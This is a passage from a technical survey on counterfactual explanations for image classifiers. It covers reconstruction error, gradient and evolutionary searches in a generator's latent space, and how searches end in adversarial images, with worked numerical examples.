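The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the reconstruction scored 0.20 in the example, the traversal would contribute 0.35 and the reconstruction −0.10, and a percentage would make no sense. Reporting both numbers is therefore safer. Scores near 0 or 1 also need care, because the probability scale compresses them. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 and a rise from 0.46 to 0.54 are both changes of 0.08, but in log-odds, ln[f/(1 − f)], the first is about five times as large.

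Chai and colleagues give evidence that the reconstruction term matters in practice. They tried to improve a classifier by averaging its output on a photograph with its outputs on variations of the reconstruction. For the attribute "smiling", accuracy was highest when the average gave part of the weight to the photograph, which they attribute to classifiers behaving differently on photographs and on imperfect reconstructions. Training the classifier on generated images often improved their results, but this doesn't work for explaining a classifier, because the retrained classifier is a different model from the one being explained.

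In some cases the reconstruction alone flips the class. Suppose the classifier scores the photograph 0.42 and the reconstruction 0.53. A search that stops as soon as the prediction changes will return the unedited reconstruction. This counts as a success in the flip rate and even looks like a very good counterfactual, since the latent code did not change. But the visible differences from the photograph are errors made by the encoder or generator.

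The opposite failure, in which the reconstruction erases a detail that the classifier used, is harder to notice. If the generator cannot produce that detail, no traversal can reveal it. For example, a classifier might separate ridden horses from loose ones by the saddle. If the reconstruction has no saddle, the score probably falls, and the traversal has to flip the prediction some other way, perhaps by adding a rider. The resulting picture suggests that the classifier looks for riders, even though it relied on the saddle in the original image.

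The score can stay the same even after such a loss. If the photograph shows both a saddle and a bridle, and either is enough for the classifier, losing the saddle in the reconstruction doesn't change the score. The counterfactual will then show the bridle disappearing, and a user would wrongly conclude that the bridle alone decides the class. Comparing scores cannot detect this, so the check has to compare the content of the images as well.

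### Checking the reconstruction

The check starts with three scores for each image: f(x), f(g(E(x))) and f(x′). Over a whole dataset, it is useful to average both the absolute value of the reconstruction shift and its signed value. Random errors cancel in the signed average, but systematic errors remain, such as a generator giving closed mouths a slight smile. StyleGAN also takes noise inputs that affect fine texture. These should stay the same for the reconstruction and the endpoint, or changes in hair and skin will count as part of the traversal.

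The next step is to set a tolerance before looking at any counterfactuals. One reasonable rule is to keep an image only if the reconstruction has the same predicted class as the photograph and its score differs by at most 0.05. The invented face would fail because its score shifted by 0.16. The right tolerance varies by study, but it should be small compared with the change the traversal is meant to explain.

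A score within the tolerance does not show that the reconstruction kept the evidence. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves a useful inequality for classifiers whose final part, the head, works on hidden features. If the head can amplify a difference between two feature vectors by at most a factor L, the error in the output is at most L times the error in the features. For a classifier with one output f(x) = σ(a·h(x) + b), where σ is the logistic function, h(x) the last hidden layer, a its weights and b a constant, this gives

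$$\big|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\lVert a\rVert}{4}\,\big\lVert h(\hat{x}) - h(x)\big\rVert, \qquad \hat{x} = g(E(x))$$

because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. Matching features therefore guarantee matching scores, but matching scores do not guarantee matching features. In the case of the horse with a saddle and a bridle, the score would agree while the features might differ, so it is worth recording the feature distance too. To judge its size, a user can compare it with the distance that a harmless change causes, such as saving the photograph again at slightly lower quality.

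A small pixel error can still change the prediction, because the factor L can be very large for a whole network. This is also why an invisible perturbation can flip a prediction. The features used to measure the error should come from the classifier under study. LPIPS takes them from another network, which may not capture a detail that affects this classifier's prediction. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) makes a related objection to a counterfactual method that uses an external encoder, since the encoder may introduce bias if it is not aligned with the target classifier.

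If the reconstruction has visibly lost something, a user can test whether it matters to the classifier by pasting the missing region from the photograph into the reconstruction and recomputing the score. A large change means the classifier responds to that region. A user with a labelled test set can also compare the classifier's accuracy on photographs and on their reconstructions. If accuracy on the reconstructions drops for one class, this suggests that the generator loses the evidence for that class.

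Any report of the results should include the number of images rejected, because rejection changes the flip rate. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 photographs fall outside the tolerance and are rejected, and 720 of the other 750 reach the target class. The flip rate is 96% of the images kept but only 72% of all the images.

The counterfactual should then be compared with the reconstruction, not the photograph. This applies to difference images, distances and tests for attributes such as gender, which the encoder may already have changed. The feature-based distances of Zaher and colleagues are measured from the reconstruction to the endpoint, but other common measures use the original image. For example, *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) edits chest X-rays with a diffusion model. It measures how well the patient's identity is preserved by the pixel distance between the original and the counterfactual,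 and the strength of the edit by the difference between the classifier's predictions for those two images. Both measures therefore include any changes made by encoding and decoding.

Finally, the rejected images may differ from those kept. Generators tend to reproduce typical photographs better, so faces with hats, hands or heavy makeup are more likely to be rejected. A user can compare the two groups on their labels, the classifier's error rate and attributes such as age or skin tone. A permutation test, which shuffles the images between the groups many times, shows how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance. If most of the rejected faces belong to older people, a finding of no age bias applies only to older people whose faces the generator could reproduce.

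The tolerance creates one such difference. A small reconstruction error can change the predicted class of a photograph near the decision boundary, so the rule about the predicted class removes many of the images the classifier was uncertain about. The remaining images are further from the boundary on average and need larger edits.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train the encoder or generator with an added loss that penalizes any difference between the classifier's score on the reconstruction, f(g(E(x))), and its score on the original, f(x). StylEx includes a loss of this kind. The loss directly reduces the reconstruction term, but the networks can lower it without restoring the lost detail. Because the score is a single number, training could reproduce it by adding a faint pattern that the classifier responds to and a person can't see. Matching the classifier's hidden features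 as well makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The trained networks also become specific to one classifier.

Another remedy keeps the photograph and adds only the difference that the edit made:

$$x'' = x + g(z') - g(z)$$

When z′ equals z, the result is exactly the photograph, so there is no reconstruction error at the starting point. However, the sum may fall outside the generator's range, in which case the latent space no longer provides its intended protection against unrealistic images. If the reconstructed mouth sits two pixels higher than the real one, subtracting it leaves a double edge. Some pixels may also fall outside the permitted brightness range. The user also has to compute f(x″), because the classifier's decision flipped on g(z′) and may not flip on x″. In the invented example, f(x″) might reach only about 0.39.

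He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, apply the difference to features inside the generator instead of to pixels. They subtract the features of a middle StyleGAN2 layer before and after an edit, and a trained network combines the result with features extracted from the source image. The remaining layers then generate the final image, so they can smooth over a small misalignment that would leave a double edge in a pixel sum.

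The middle layer is also an example of a richer feature space, because it holds far more numbers than the latent code and ties them to positions in the image. He and Gori measured the improvement with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a higher value means less pixel error. On healthy brain scans, the ratio rose from 24.0 to 38.2 decibels and the mean squared error fell from 0.004 to 0.0002, but the share of edited scans that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class fell from 93.9% to 91.4%. On blood cells, the ratio rose even more, from 22.4 to 42.0 decibels, and the share of edited images assigned to the intended class rose slightly, from 97.9% to 98.1%.

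The small loss on brain scans may occur because the extra features preserve some of the original class after the edit. As with W+, a representation that stores more of the photograph leaves less for the latent code to control. He and Gori generate their images without the classifier, by swapping the features that distinguish two groups of scans. Their figures therefore measure how well the feature space reconstructs and edits images, not whether it helps to explain a particular model.

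### Copying unedited regions: CLEAR

The last remedy copies every pixel outside the edited region from the original photograph. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use it in *CLEAR*, which generates counterfactuals with a flow model in a VAE's latent space. They give two reasons why latent methods have been less faithful to the original image than pixel-based methods. The VAE's reconstruction introduces errors, and the classifier's gradient can oppose the direction in which the flow model moves the code.

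CLEAR encodes the photograph with a pretrained VAE and mixes the code with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40. The flow model then removes the noise in 20 steps. At each step, CLEAR decodes an estimate of the finished image, computes the classifier's gradient, and weakens any part of the gradient that opposes the flow. It applies the gradient only inside a mask, which it updates at every step using Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the regions that most influence a class score. For smiles, the mask starts from the top 5% of pixels. The method keeps the largest connected piece and widens it slightly.

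Limiting the edit in latent space does not keep the background intact, since the VAE still decodes the whole image. The final step therefore combines the two pictures:

$$x' = M \odot \hat{x}_1 + (1 - M) \odot x$$

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, x̂₁ is the decoded image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. To measure the effect of this step, Zeng and colleagues repeated the smile experiment on CelebA-HQ without it. The mean squared error outside the mask was then 0.011 instead of zero, and the FID rose from 2.18 to 3.52. The average number of unrelated attributes that changed rose from 1.30 to 1.61. The flip rate was 99.6% in both versions.

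Zeng and colleagues attribute the background error to the VAE. Some of it may also come from the flow model, which has to rebuild the background from a partly noisy code. Either way, a newer generator did not remove the problem. An earlier latent diffusion method, ECED, deals with it by fine-tuning the VAE's decoder for each image, much as pivotal tuning does for a GAN. This gives up part of the speed that makes latent methods attractive, as Zeng and colleagues point out, whereas copying pixels takes almost no time.

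The error outside the mask is zero because those pixels are copied. As Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the mask is in the right place or that its edge has no visible seam. The method keeps only the largest connected piece, so it may exclude a second feature elsewhere, such as the eyes in a smile. If the classifier uses that feature, the counterfactual cannot show it. The VAE still redraws everything inside the mask, where the decisive detail is most likely to be, so the reconstruction can still change the score.

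The two-part check therefore needs a different middle image here. A plain reconstruction of the whole photograph would include background errors that the final picture does not contain. A suitable middle image comes from running the same flow from the same noise without the classifier's guidance, then copying in the photograph outside the same final mask. The difference in score between this image and the photograph comes from encoding and regeneration, and the rest of the change in score comes from the guided edit.

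## Searching the latent space with the classifier's gradient

Once a photograph has a code, the simplest search for a counterfactual changes that code in small steps along the classifier's gradient. Joshi and colleagues described this search in 2018 and called it xGEM. Most later gradient searches have the same structure but change the loss, the distance measure or the stopping rule.

### The xGEM procedure

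The search starts from z = E(x) and minimizes the latent-space objective introduced earlier, here called J:

$$J(z) = d\big(x, g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z)), y'\big)$$

The loss ℓ is the one that trained the classifier, computed as if the target class y′ were the correct label. Each step moves the code against the gradient of J, scaled by a step size η:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z J(z)$$

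Algorithm 1 in the paper has a plus sign here. With a plus, each step would raise J and move the image away from both the photograph and the target class. The paper defines an xGEM as a minimum, so the plus is almost certainly a misprint, and anyone who copies the pseudocode has to change it to a minus.

The gradient comes from the chain rule. With x′ = g(z) for the current image,

$$\nabla_z J = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\Big[\nabla_{x'}\,d(x, x') + \lambda\,\nabla_{x'}\,\ell\big(f(x'), y'\big)\Big]$$

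The bracket contains one number per pixel, giving that pixel's effect on the objective. The matrix ∂g/∂z has one column for each number in the code, describing how the whole picture changes when that number changes. The product therefore measures how well the effect of each number in the code matches the desired change in pixels. If no small change of the code can produce a certain pattern of noise, that pattern contributes nothing to the product, even if the classifier responds to it strongly. In practice, software passes the gradient back through the classifier and then through the generator, without building the matrix.

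The search needs the classifier's gradient, so it does not work with an online service that returns only predictions. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call the classifier a black box.

### A worked example on a parabola

Numbers make the parabola illustration from the xGEM paper easier to follow. Suppose the generator turns a single number z into the point g(z) = (z, z²), and an invented classifier computes

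$$a(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2, \qquad f(x) = \sigma\big(a(x)\big)$$

where a is the logit, or log-odds, and σ the logistic function. The decision boundary is the line a = 0.

The search starts at z = 0, the point (0, 0), where f is 0.12. The nearest boundary point in the plane is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.89. No code produces this point, because 0.4² is 0.16, not 0.8, so it represents an adversarial image. On the curve the logit is 2z² + z − 2, and the chain rule gives its slope as (1, 2z)·(1, 2) = 1 + 4z. At z = 0 the slope is 1, so the search moves right. It reaches the boundary at z = 0.781, the point (0.781, 0.610), which is 0.99 from the start, about 11% farther than the nearest boundary point in the plane.

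Starting from z = −0.5 gives a worse result. The classifier's score is again 0.12, but the slope is −1, so the search moves left. It crosses the boundary at z = −1.281, which is 1.59 away from the starting point, although the crossing on the right is only 1.33 away. To reach the right-hand crossing, the search would first have to pass z = −0.25, where the logit is lowest, and a gradient step driven by the classifier term alone never goes toward a lower score. The distance term cannot correct the first step either, because its gradient is zero at a perfect reconstruction, where the distance is at its minimum.

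The left crossing is nearer in latent space, at a distance of 0.78 compared with 1.28 for the other crossing, but it changes the image more. A search that penalizes latent distance would therefore favor the left crossing.

The usual remedy is to run the search from several codes near E(x) and keep the result closest to the reconstruction. If the starting codes in the example come from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, about 31% of them lie to the right of −0.25 and lead to the nearer crossing. Five restarts then find it with a probability of about 84%. A real code has hundreds of dimensions and an unknown number of crossings, so nobody can calculate this probability for a face, and every restart takes as much computation as the first run. If several restarts end in visibly different images, the first counterfactual was only one of several possible ones.

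### What λ, the step size and the stopping rule change

In xGEM's formula, a larger λ gives more weight to the classifier. The table shows where searches on the parabola end if they run until J stops falling, using squared distance for d and cross-entropy for ℓ.

| Starting code | λ | Final code | Final f | Distance moved | Prediction flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.629 | 0.36 | 0.74 | No |
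| 0 | 2 | 0.825 | 0.55 | 1.07 | Yes |
| −0.5 | 2 | −1.03 | 0.29 | 0.98 | No |
| −0.5 | 5 | −1.33 | 0.55 | 1.73 | Yes |

From z = 0, the search stops short of the boundary if λ is below about 1.68. From z = −0.5, the leftward search needs a λ of at least 4.2 to cross it. The search in the third row reaches only a local minimum, where J is about 3.43. With the same λ of 2 and the same original point, a restart at z = 0 crosses the boundary on the right and reaches a lower J of about 3.15. A failed search therefore does not prove that the generator cannot produce a counterfactual.

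The step size determines how far the last step overshoots. Starting from z = 0 and following the logit alone, a step size of 0.1 crosses the boundary at the fifth step but lands at z = 1.09, which is 1.62 from the start. A step size of 0.01 takes 37 steps and lands at z = 0.817, which is 1.06 from the start. The overshoot adds changes to the image that the flip did not need. Bisecting between the last two codes until the score is close to one half corrects this with little computation.

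The algorithm in the xGEM paper runs until it converges, but the paper's text describes a search that stops when the label switches to the target. With λ = 2 and a start at z = 0, the first rule gives z = 0.825 and the second gives a code just past 0.781. Stopping at the switch makes the smaller change, but leaves the image so close to the boundary that saving it in a compressed format might switch the label back. Setting a target probability of, say, 0.75 avoids this but requires a larger edit.

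### REVISE and the position of λ

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, applied the same search to people who want a better outcome from an automated decision, such as a refused loan. Their method, REVISE, encodes the applicant's data with a VAE, takes gradient steps in the latent space, and stops as soon as the decision changes. Its objective puts λ on the other term:

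$$\min_{z}\; \ell\big(f(g(z)), y'\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, g(z)\big)$$

A large λ now keeps the result close to its starting point. The two papers give λ = 0.01 for what appears to be the same experiment on hair colour in CelebA, but that value has nearly opposite effects in the two formulas. Anyone repeating the experiment should try it in both.

Joshi and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation and tested values from 0.00001 to 10 on a set of credit card records. For a linear classifier, the average movement of the code grew from 0.007 to 0.48 as λ increased, but the average distance between the original record and the result stayed between 3,607 and 3,608. The distance would have changed too if the code's movement had caused most of it, so nearly all of it is probably reconstruction error, present before the first step. A large λ then makes the search reduce the reconstruction error as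 well as limit the edit, which would also explain why the code moved further as λ increased. Measuring d from the reconstruction g(E(x)) instead of from x removes this conflict.

The same experiment shows that a generated record can be impossible. Joshi and colleagues point out that one suggested profile has a most recent bill of 2,060 but a maximum bill over the last six months of 1,549. An image has no such numbers to compare, so an equally impossible face could go unnoticed.

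REVISE has remained a common baseline. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) still uses it, alongside two methods that search directly in the input space.

### The first GAN versions

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, run the search with GANs. They measure distance as the sum of absolute pixel differences and weight the classifier's loss by λ, as in xGEM. They find the smallest change by repeating the search, adjusting λ by bisection each time. On the parabola, with each search starting from z = 0, the solutions would approach 1.68. Every value of λ requires a complete search, so ten rounds of bisection take ten times as much computation as one run.

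Pixel distance also favours edits that affect a small part of the image. A slight change of lighting alters every pixel, so it carries a large penalty, while a new earring alters few. If a classifier responds to both, the search is more likely to show the earring.

For handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues used a GAN with a code of only ten numbers. They also ran the search toward the digit's current class, raising the classifier's confidence instead of changing its decision. The digits became more regular, which shows what the classifier treats as a typical 4 or 7.

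For faces, Liu and colleagues used AttGAN, a network that edits a photograph according to a list of attributes such as hair colour, baldness and glasses. The search changes these attribute values instead of an unlabelled latent code, so the result comes with a description of what changed. The classifier under study separated young faces from old ones. AttGAN also has a young/old attribute, and an unrestricted search would simply have changed that, so they fixed it and let the search change the other twelve attributes.

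When the search changed three women's faces from "young" to "old" according to the classifier, all three gained glasses. In CelebA, people labelled old wear glasses far more often than people labelled young, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned the association from its training data. This is better evidence than glasses appearing in an ordinary latent search, because AttGAN has a separate control for glasses and the age control stayed fixed. But AttGAN also learned from CelebA, and may add slight signs of age when it adds glasses. Pasting the same pair of glasses onto photographs of young people would test the classifier without adding those signs.

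### Paths through a third class

With more than two classes, a search can pass through classes other than the starting class and the target. Joshi and colleagues report an example from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a VAE with a 100-dimensional latent space. They started from a 5 and aimed for a 7, and the classifier's label changed from 5 to 8 before it changed to 7. They say the images in between already look like a 7 to a person, and conclude that the classifier is biased toward predicting 8.

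The path identifies particular images that people read as 7 but this classifier labels as 8, which an accuracy figure would not reveal. It does not show that the classifier places 8 between 5 and 7 in general, because another 5 or another starting code might lead directly to 7. The intermediate images are also VAE outputs that may not resemble any digit in the training set, so the classifier may not make the same mistakes on real handwriting. A user could test this by finding real sevens with similar strokes and checking how the classifier labels them.

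The stopping rule matters more in such cases. A search that stops at the first change of label would return an 8 as the counterfactual of the 5. If the question is about 7, the search has to continue until the classifier predicts 7.

Two other paths in the same experiment show different mistakes. On one, a small smudge was enough to make the classifier label a 1 as an 8. On the other, the search started from a 7, aimed for a 6, and ended at an image that looks like a 0. The classifier labeled that image a 6, so the search reached its target, but the image does not show what makes a digit a 6.

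When Liu and colleagues tried to turn a 9 into a 2 or a 6, the drawing first became a 0. This differs from the xGEM case, where the drawing and the label disagreed. The detour through 0 may only reflect where the GAN places zeros in its ten-dimensional space. Repeating the search with a second generator would help to show whether the GAN or the classifier caused it, since a detour caused by the classifier should tend to reappear.

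### Flat gradients

A search can also stall because the gradient almost disappears. How soon this happens depends on the loss. For a classifier with logit a and probability f = σ(a), where the target is f = 1, the slopes with respect to a have these sizes:

| Quantity the search follows | Size of the slope | At f = 0.001 | At f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability f | f(1 − f) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
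| Squared error (1 − f)² | 2f(1 − f)² | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Cross-entropy −ln f | 1 − f | 0.999 | 0.01 |

At f = 0.001, the classifier is confident in the original class. The slope of cross-entropy is still near its maximum there, while the slopes of the other two losses are almost zero. If a search barely moves from a confident starting image, changing the loss may be enough to fix it. Adam, a common optimizer, also helps because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, but this fails once the gradient is close to zero.

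At f = 0.99 all three slopes are small. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues argue in *Clarity* (2024) that this second kind of flatness explains many poor counterfactuals. They conjecture that, because a classifier trained on images sees almost no examples between the classes, its probability tends to jump from near 0 to near 1 within a narrow zone. Just past the boundary, the search would then reach a plateau and stop there because little gradient is left. The classifier is already certain at that point, although the picture may still be an ambiguous mixture. The plateau matters most to a user who wants a clear member of the new class, because a search that ends at f = 0.5 stops before reaching it.

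Averaging REVISE's loss over an ensemble of classifiers improved the digits only slightly. This fits the paper's explanation, since classifiers trained in the same way should have similar plateaus. Some of the ensemble's results were still unrealistic, as when changing an 8 to a 0, or did not belong to the target class, as when changing a 3 to an 8.

Clarity, their own method, trains the ensemble on the VAE's latent codes instead of on images. The codes of different classes lie closer together than the images do, and Theobald and colleagues say this makes the probability rise more gradually between them. The search minimizes the average loss plus the latent distance to the original code, and it decodes an image only at the end. Skipping the decoder and most of the classifier at every step makes it about ten times faster than REVISE. The latent classifiers reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared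 with 99% for one trained on images. When the task was to change hair colour on CelebA, the ensemble version of REVISE altered gender or added makeup more often than Clarity did. Theobald and colleagues based this comparison on example images, without measurements, and chose λ for each method by eye.

With this repair, the counterfactuals explain a new classifier instead of the original one. Theobald and colleagues state that Clarity cannot be applied to a classifier that takes images as input. An earlier version of the paper, *Clarity* (2022), describes the method as unsuitable for debugging an external classifier. A hospital that already uses an X-ray classifier would learn from Clarity how a new classifier behaves, one whose only input is the output of the VAE's encoder. The hospital could train the new classifier to imitate the old one's outputs, but it would then need to check each counterfactual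 with the original model.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, also describe Clarity's smoother boundaries as coming at the cost of retraining. Their method, PLACE, keeps the image classifier fixed and replaces its loss with

$$\max\big(0.5 + \epsilon - f(g(z)),\; 0\big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.05$$

This term becomes zero once the target class reaches a probability of 0.55, so the search no longer depends on the classifier's gradient beyond that point. Another term then works to make the image a convincing member of the class by rewarding codes that are probable for that class. It computes these probabilities with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can compute how probable a code is.

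PLACE therefore avoids the plateau after the boundary without retraining the classifier. The loss is still flat when the search starts from a confident prediction, because it follows the probability itself, whose slope is f(1 − f). Lenkiewicz and colleagues give this term a weight of 1,000 on CelebA, which may compensate for the flatness. In their tests, PLACE, Clarity and REVISE all flipped every prediction, which suggests that the plateau harms the images more than it lowers the flip rate. The flow also makes the images harder to interpret, because changes that make the code more typical of smiling faces may appear in the picture even if the classifier ignores them.

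### Search without gradients

Some classifiers, such as commercial services, return predictions but no gradients. A user could estimate the gradient by changing each latent number slightly and querying the classifier again, but a code of 512 numbers would need 512 queries per step. Sobieski and Biecek write that predictions alone carry a much weaker signal than gradients, which makes it harder to change only the relevant parts of an image.

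Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, use an evolution strategy, which tries random changes and keeps the best. It draws 50 random codes, generates their images, and asks the classifier for its predictions. The ten codes whose predictions come closest to the target survive. Each survivor produces two altered copies by adding a random vector v with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. If the survivor came from an earlier alteration μ, the new one is partly a repeat of it:

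$$v \leftarrow 0.3\,\mu + 0.7\,v$$

The search then selects the best ten again from the old and new codes, and continues until all ten are close enough to the target. Because only useful changes survive, the repeated part, called momentum, tends to point in a helpful direction.

Barbalau and colleagues tested this on a facial expression classifier. In each of 1,000 runs, the search had to find an image that the classifier assigned to a chosen expression with more than 95% confidence.

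| Search method | Successful runs | Average classifier calls | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 s |
| Evolution strategy | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 s |
| Evolution strategy with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 s |

The other 45 gradient runs got stuck. In preliminary trials without momentum, the gradients shrank from about 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸ within five steps. This may be partly due to the squared-error loss, which is nearly flat at both ends. Gradient descent also started each run from one code, while the evolution strategy started from 50, so many of the failed runs might have succeeded with restarts. The evolution strategy is faster mostly because it evaluates codes in batches and skips the backward pass. Its saving in classifier calls is much smaller, about 30%.

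The parabola shows why random search can escape local traps. From z = −0.5, about 16% of random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 land to the right of z = 0, where the score is higher than at the start. If the random search keeps one of these points, it can continue from there to the nearer crossing that the gradient search missed.

Barbalau and colleagues search for any image with the desired prediction rather than starting from a given photograph, so their images are not yet counterfactuals. To explain a photograph, a user would draw the first codes around E(x) and add the distance to the reconstruction to the selection rule. The method also needs probabilities, because if the service returns only a class name, all codes on the same side of the boundary score equally. At about 263 calls per image, explaining 1,000 photographs would take about 263,000 queries, which may exceed what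 a paid service allows.

In one test, Barbalau and colleagues trained a VAE without any surprised faces, and the search still found images that the classifier labelled as surprised. They consider these images realistic and take them as evidence that the method generalizes. But the images could also show that the classifier labels a face as surprised when it has a widened eye or an open mouth taken from another expression.

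### Searching without a distance term

Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker, who wrote *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), remove the distance term and with it the choice of λ. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, encodes the image and raises the classifier's score directly:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(g(z))$$

The plus sign is correct this time because the search maximizes. It stops when f reaches a target, which was 0.75 for images that started below 0.5. For the others, the search lowers f to 0.25. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops early, and nothing in the search corrects features that drift along the way.

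*Latent-CF* (2020) followed the classifier's gradient through an autoencoder's latent space until the image reached a desired class probability. Goldwasser and Hooker later presented repeated gradient ascent as new for counterfactuals, though *Latent-CF* had already used it. Their paper adds a way to use unmodified generators such as StyleGAN3, and a score for what changed.

The score requires labels for attributes such as lipstick, facial hair or glasses. For each attribute, Goldwasser and Hooker train a simple logistic regression that predicts it from the latent code, using 10,000 encoded CelebA photographs. If h_a(z) is the predicted probability of attribute a, its score for one counterfactual is

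$$\phi_a = h_a(z') - h_a(z)$$

A score of −0.6 for lipstick means the predicted probability of lipstick fell by 0.6. Both codes lie in the generator's latent space, so the comparison excludes changes caused by reconstructing the photograph.

The scores of 100 counterfactuals are combined to describe the classifier as a whole. The sign is reversed where the search lowered the classifier's output, so that opposite edits don't cancel. For classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender, the largest scores were for makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows, which the models associated with looking young, attractive and female.

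The method also helped explain mistakes on digits. Goldwasser and Hooker trained a network for only one pass through the data so it would make enough errors, then searched from each misclassified digit toward its correct class. The search gave a 6 that the network had classified as a 0 a longer stroke at the top left. In a 7 classified as a 1, it corrected a tip that dipped too far.

The attribute scores describe the edit, but they do not prove that the classifier uses each attribute. Makeup and lipstick usually occur together in CelebA, so a regression for one partly detects the other, and both may receive high scores when only one affects the classifier. Attributes without a label receive no score. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became visibly shorter, but the scores did not include this change because CelebA has no label for hair length. Wavy hair, the closest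 label, ranked high for that classifier instead.

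## Keeping the search away from adversarial endpoints

A latent search can produce an adversarial endpoint, an image that reaches the target score for the new class but does not show that class. One of the xGEM searches ended at a digit that looked like a 0 but that the classifier labelled as a 6. Restricting the search to a generator's images excludes most noise, but not these endpoints.

The search may move the code far from any code the generator decoded in training. The generator then has to extrapolate, and may distort the image in ways that happen to raise the classifier's score for the target class. Even near familiar codes, a powerful generator can combine slight changes in skin texture, hair and shading in a huge number of ways. A classifier may react strongly to a combination that a person would not notice.

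A pixel-based distance term makes this worse, because it favours faint changes spread over the whole picture. In a 128 × 128 colour image with brightness values from 0 to 1, changing all 49,152 values by 0.01 is practically invisible and adds about 4.9 to the squared distance. A smile that changes 1,500 values by 0.3 adds 135. If both flip the prediction, the invisible change scores better on the objective.

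### Endpoints on and off the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial images lie on the data manifold. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then attacked a classifier by changing pixels, and looked for the letter on the manifold closest to each adversarial image. This was almost always the original letter, so the attack had left the manifold almost at right angles instead of moving along it toward another letter. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) explain that a classifier trains only on images near the manifold, so training doesn't determine how its score should change in directions that leave it.

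Adversarial images also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues define one as an image x̃, made from an image x of class y, for which

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\,|\,\tilde{x}) > p(y'\,|\,\tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other class } y'$$

Here f(x̃) is the predicted class and p is the true probability of each class. The prediction has changed, but the image still most probably belongs to its old class. Such images can be found by training a separate generator for each class and searching its latent space with the classifier's gradient. Removing the tail of a handwritten 8 changed one prediction, and removing the collar of a pullover in a set of clothing pictures changed another. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones.

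The attack is almost the same as a counterfactual search. The main difference is that a counterfactual search uses one generator for all classes, so the image can become a real member of the target class. The objective doesn't require this, however, because it includes the classifier's output but not the image's true class. By the definition above, a young face that the classifier labels "old" once glasses are added is also adversarial, even though it may reveal a bias.

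Zaher and colleagues use the terms "on the manifold" and "off the manifold" for endpoints of latent searches. They define the data manifold as the generator's range, so strictly speaking no generated image could be off it. Their examples, a leaf with an unnatural spike and a face stretched below the chin, make sense if "off the manifold" means unlike real images. An endpoint on the manifold is harder to recognize because it may be an image of an ordinary cat that the classifier labels as a dog. Keeping the search near real data helps avoid distorted images like the leaf, but it doesn't help avoid realistic, misclassified images like the cat.

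### Measuring latent steps in the image

Most of the proposed fixes change how the search measures a step. Equal steps in latent space can change the image by very different amounts because the generator is nonlinear. On the parabola used earlier, where g(z) = (z, z²), a step of 0.1 moves the image by about 0.1 near z = 0 but by about 0.28 near z = −1.28. This is why the left-hand crossing was closer in latent space but farther in image space.

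For a small step δ, the image changes by approximately Jδ, where J = ∂g/∂z is the generator's matrix of derivatives. The squared length of this change is (Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀJᵀJδ. Pixel distance may be a poor measure, so suppose a matrix G gives the cost of each kind of image change instead. The squared length is then

$$(J\delta)^\top G\,(J\delta) = \delta^\top \big(J^\top G J\big)\,\delta$$

The pullback metric M = JᵀGJ measures each latent step by the size of the image change it produces, and it varies from one latent code to another because J does.

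Suppose an invented generator has a code of two numbers and an image of three pixels. The first number moves the mouth, which covers two pixels, and the second changes the skin texture in the third pixel:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

With plain pixel distance, G is the identity matrix and M = JᵀJ. A step of 0.1 in the first number, which moves the mouth, has length √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5 in the image. The same step in the second number, which changes the texture, has length √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05. If G gave the texture pixel a weight of 400, the texture step's length would rise to 1.0, twice that of the mouth step.

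### Dropping the distance term

Dombrowski and colleagues remove the distance term, which rewards faint pixel changes. Their search works like the later Counterfactual Attacks, and returns nothing if it doesn't reach the chosen confidence within a fixed number of steps. On CelebA, it changed a "not blond" face into one classified as blond with a probability of about 0.99, and the hair visibly changed. A search over pixels reached the same probability by adding noise.

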